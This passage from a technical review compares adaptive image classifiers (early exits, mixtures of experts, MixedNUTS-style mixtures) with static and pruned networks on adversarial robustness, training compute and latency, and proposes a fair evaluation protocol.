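| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 63.35% | – | 0.74 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 67.31% | 0.44 | 0.55 |

Both gains shrink by about three quarters as the baseline improves. When two methods fix the same weakness, the second adds less, and the weakness here is probably overfitting to a small training set. Extra exits or experts may also work partly by reducing overfitting. If so, a gain of one point over a network trained on 50,000 images could be a quarter of a point over one trained on 20 million, which is less than the sampling error. No published test could show whether this happens with any of the adaptive networks described so far.

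The training recipe affects robust accuracy even without generated images. The WideResNet-34-10 of Mądry and colleagues reaches 44.04 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, while the best recipe on RobustBench for the same architecture and data reaches 58.04 percent, a difference of 14 points.

Two of the mixtures of experts, AdvMoE and RT-ER, compare poorly with the static ResNet-18 in the first table. AdvMoE's ResNet-18 version had 46.44 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, six points less than the static network. RT-ER had 54.36 percent, about two points more than the static network, but it stores four ResNet-18s and its standard accuracy was ten points lower, at 75.92 percent against 85.71, which is a poor trade. The recipes differ, so the comparison doesn't show that using experts does harm, but it does show that someone with enough compute for one ResNet-18 would currently do better with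 the static network.

Shortcuts in testing can also produce gains of this size. The 2026 paper *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* tested robust models on a quarter of the images and left out one of AutoAttack's four attacks, which it reports raised scores by about 0.5 points over those on RobustBench. For static networks, Bartoldson and colleagues report a difference of about one point between 40-step PGD and AutoAttack. A comparison is reliable only if both networks are evaluated with the same full test.

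### Static pruning as a rival

Pruning removes weights permanently, so it saves storage regardless of the input and leaves no gate to attack. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reported that moderately pruned networks resisted attacks better than dense ones, while very sparse networks did worse. This evidence came mainly from networks without adversarial training.

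A linear classifier shows why sparsity might help. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, first compress the image with a matrix W and then classify it with weights u. If the correct class leads by a margin m, no perturbation can change the label as long as every pixel moves by less than

$$\epsilon=\frac{m}{\|W^\top u\|_1}$$

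The denominator is the sum of the absolute weights that the classifier effectively puts on each pixel. For example, weights of 0.1 on 100 pixels add up to 10, while weights of 0.5 on four pixels add up to 2. At the same margin, the sparse classifier therefore tolerates five times as large a change per pixel. However, both sets of weights have a Euclidean length of 1, so the sparse classifier has no advantage against an attacker with a limit on Euclidean distance. Steunou and colleagues argue that sparsity helps in both cases, but this example shows that it need not. The margin may also shrink when the classifier uses fewer pixels. Their experiments used handwritten digits and a two-class version of CIFAR-10.

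Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini (2026), in *Domain-Aware Pruning*, report the most striking recent result. They wanted a network that copes with new styles of picture, so they trained a ResNet-50 on several styles and looked at each weight's gradient in each style. If the gradients agree in sign, the weight probably encodes something common to all styles, and the method tends to keep it. The method learns which weights to keep without changing their values, and here it removed 80 percent of them. These are the results under PGD on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches:

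| Budget | Dense, familiar styles | 80% sparse, familiar styles | Dense, new style | 80% sparse, new style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.98% | 96.19% | 84.37% | 85.20% |
| 1/255 | 64.98% | 84.98% | 46.12% | 65.00% |
| 2/255 | 35.52% | 69.32% | 24.38% | 46.24% |
| 4/255 | 15.67% | 40.67% | 11.69% | 21.85% |
| 8/255 | 5.66% | 12.41% | 4.44% | 4.06% |

The sparse network also did better under the one-step attack. But neither network had any adversarial training, PGD ran for at most ten steps, and Sazdar and colleagues didn't use AutoAttack. At 8/255 both networks have very low accuracy. The sparse network had gone through an extra round of training to choose its weights. If that round made its predictions more confident, the cross-entropy gradients would shrink and PGD would find fewer errors. An attack with the ratio loss would show whether this happened.

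Pruning looks less impressive with adversarial training, though still useful. HYDRA, by Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), removes weights according to their effect on the loss under attack, then trains the remaining ones adversarially. On RobustBench, its compressed WideResNet-28-10 has a standard accuracy of 88.98 percent and an accuracy of 57.14 percent under AutoAttack. A dense network of the same architecture, also trained with extra data, has 89.69 and 59.53 percent. Compression therefore lowered standard accuracy by 0.7 points and robust accuracy by 2.4. ATMC, the compression method that came within 0.3 points of the RDI-Net, also used adversarial training.

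### Rewiring during training

Dynamic sparse training achieves a similar result by removing and regrowing connections while the network learns. *Sparsity Winning Twice* (2022), by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, combined it with adversarial training to reduce robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images peaks partway through training and then declines while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising.

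On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, they reported that sparse training narrowed the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images by 34 percent, reduced the late decline by 4 percent and cut FLOPs by almost 88 percent. The narrower gap doesn't necessarily mean better robustness on test images, because a sparse network has less capacity to memorise its training images, and the gap narrows whenever training accuracy falls, even if test accuracy doesn't change. The reduction in FLOPs is the stronger argument for the method. RobustBench lists one network from a related method that rewires a compressed ResNet-18 during training. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 40.41 percent, 12 points lower than that of the dense ResNet-18 in the first table, though their training recipes differed.

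Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found in *Dynamic Sparse Training versus Dense Training* that networks trained with dynamic sparsity often beat dense ones on corrupted images, particularly when only 10 to 50 percent of the connections were missing. These results don't measure robustness to adversarial examples. Corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression don't depend on the network, whereas an attacker searches for the change that harms a particular network most. A network can therefore handle corruptions well and still fail on every attacked image, and RobustBench ranks the two kinds of robustness separately.

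### Mixing a standard and a robust classifier

Another way to recover standard accuracy is to run an ordinary classifier and a robust one together. In adaptive smoothing, by Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2024), the predicted probabilities are

$$p(x)=\big(1-\alpha(x)\big)\,p_{\text{std}}(x)+\alpha(x)\,p_{\text{rob}}(x)$$

where a small third network looks at the image and sets α between 0 and 1. Ideally α is low for clean images and high for attacked ones.

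The mixture can be right when one of its two parts is wrong. In an invented example, both images show a cat and α is 0.8.

| | Clean: cat | Clean: dog | Attacked: cat | Attacked: dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | 99% | 1% | 1% | 99% |
| Robust classifier | 40% | 50% | 70% | 20% |
| Mixture | 52% | 40% | 56% | 36% |

When the robust classifier misclassifies a clean image, it has low confidence, so the standard classifier's more confident prediction determines the output. Under attack, the standard classifier is confidently wrong, but the robust classifier is confident enough to override it. The scheme depends on the robust classifier being more confident when it is right under attack than when it is wrong on a clean image.

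Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, strengthen this property. They keep α fixed and replace the third network with a nonlinear function applied to the robust classifier's raw outputs. They choose the function's three adjustable numbers by grid search so that the classifier's confidence separates the two cases better. The table compares both methods with static networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The second accuracy in each pair is the robust one.

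| Classifier | Parameters | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 93.25% / 70.69% | 75.22% / 42.66% |
| Adaptive smoothing | 567 million | 95.23% / 68.06% | 85.21% / 38.72% |
| MixedNUTS | 500 million | 95.19% / 69.71% | 83.08% / 41.80% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 95.76% / 74.97% | 82.45% / 44.07% |

MixedNUTS is two points above the WideResNet in standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 and one point below it in robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100 it gains almost eight points and loses less than one, an excellent trade-off. Part of the gain comes from data, however, because the standard classifiers were trained on large outside collections of photographs. The static ViT-L/2 had only generated images as extra data, and it beats both mixtures on CIFAR-10 with far fewer parameters. On CIFAR-100 its standard accuracy is 0.6 points lower than that of MixedNUTS, but its robust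 accuracy is 2.3 points higher. A mixture's robust half can be replaced with a better model, so a ViT-L/2 might also benefit from being used in a mixture.

Both methods adapt the answer to the input, but like the soft mixtures of experts, they save no computation, because they run both classifiers on every image. A gate that ran only one classifier per image would save some, but the attacker would then try to steer attacked images to the standard classifier.

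### Costs that FLOPs leave out

V-MoE stores 981 million parameters, which take 3.9 gigabytes at four bytes each. The larger static ViT was about as robust and takes 0.8 gigabytes, so V-MoE needs five times the memory to save 31 percent of the operations.

Graphics processors are fast because they handle many images at once, and adaptive networks break up these batches. Suppose each image has an 80 percent chance of leaving at the first exit. The chance that a whole batch of 32 leaves there is 0.8³², or less than 0.1 percent. The network must almost always continue with the remaining images, about six on average, and these take nearly as long as a full batch because the chip is built for larger batches. Mixture-of-experts networks have a similar problem. If a router spreads 32 images at random over four experts, the busiest gets about 11 on average instead of 8, and if the experts run side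 by side, the others sit idle until it finishes.

Reducing the number of operations therefore does not always make a network faster. The token-dropping transformer performed a third fewer operations but ran more slowly. Similarly, Sazdar and colleagues concede that pruning scattered individual weights brings no speed-up without special support for sparse matrices. Even between static networks, parameter count is a poor guide to operation count. The WideResNet-70-16 has three times as many parameters as the ViT-B/2 but needs only 1.8 times as many operations.

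Reports of inference FLOPs don't include the compute used for training. If a forward pass takes one unit of compute, an ordinary training step takes about three. Ten PGD steps take about 20, since each needs a forward pass and a gradient for the image, and a TRADES update on the clean and perturbed images adds six. The total of 26 units is about 8.7 times an ordinary step, close to the ninefold increase that Bartoldson and colleagues give for adversarial training. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) attributes the difficulty of training larger robust models to this extra compute.

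Adaptive networks often need even more computation to train. AdvMoE computes two attacks per iteration. Max-average training of seven evenly spaced exits, with ten PGD steps for each, would take roughly 30 times as much computation as ordinary training, even after accounting for the shorter paths to the early exits. A static network could also use that extra computation. When Wu and colleagues trained the ViT-B/2 for 6,000 epochs instead of 2,000, its robust accuracy rose by 1.2 points, slightly more than the RDI-Net's lead over its static baseline.

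### Designing a fair comparison

A fair test would give every network the same training images, real and generated, and the same total training computation. Each network should get its own settings, chosen with the same number of trial runs on images outside the test set, because the best settings can differ between architectures. Wu and colleagues found that a ViT-B/2 reached 75.06 percent standard accuracy with the optimiser normally used for WideResNets and 94.35 percent with another. The best TRADES weight was 3 for the transformer and 5 for WideResNets.

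One baseline is not enough, because different static networks rule out different explanations:

| Static baseline | Explanation it rules out if the adaptive network wins |
|---|---|
| The trained adaptive network with its gate fixed to one path | The training method helped, and choosing per input did not |
| A network with the same active parameters | The adaptive network just does more work per image |
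| A network with the same total parameters | The extra stored weights would have helped without a gate |
| A pruned network with the same measured latency | Ordinary compression would have saved as much |

The first of these takes little compute but is rarely done. Xu, Zhang and colleagues did it with a WideResNet and found that its five-point gain came from training with extra exits and remained when the network did not use them. Puigcerver and colleagues came closest to doing the rest with V-MoE, but they adversarially fine-tuned only the smaller of their two static ViTs.

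Each network should be trained at several TRADES weights to give a curve of robust accuracy against standard accuracy. The adaptive network is better only where its curve lies above the static network's. All the networks should be tested with the full AutoAttack, and the adaptive network should also be tested with attacks that target its gate.

The number of test images limits how small a difference anyone can detect. If exactly one of two networks is right on 10 percent of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is √(0.10/10,000), or 0.32 points, so a lead of one point is convincing for that pair of networks but a lead of 0.3 is not. Accuracy also varies between training runs. At the usual budgets (8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet), Huang, Chen and Lin found standard deviations in robust accuracy across repeated runs of 0.03 to 0.2 points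 on CIFAR-10 and up to 0.44 on ImageNet, so each point on the curve needs at least three runs.

Evaluations should report latency and memory use on named hardware, for single images and for full batches. They should give both the average latency and the time for the slowest 1 percent of images, and repeat both measurements under a slowdown attack.
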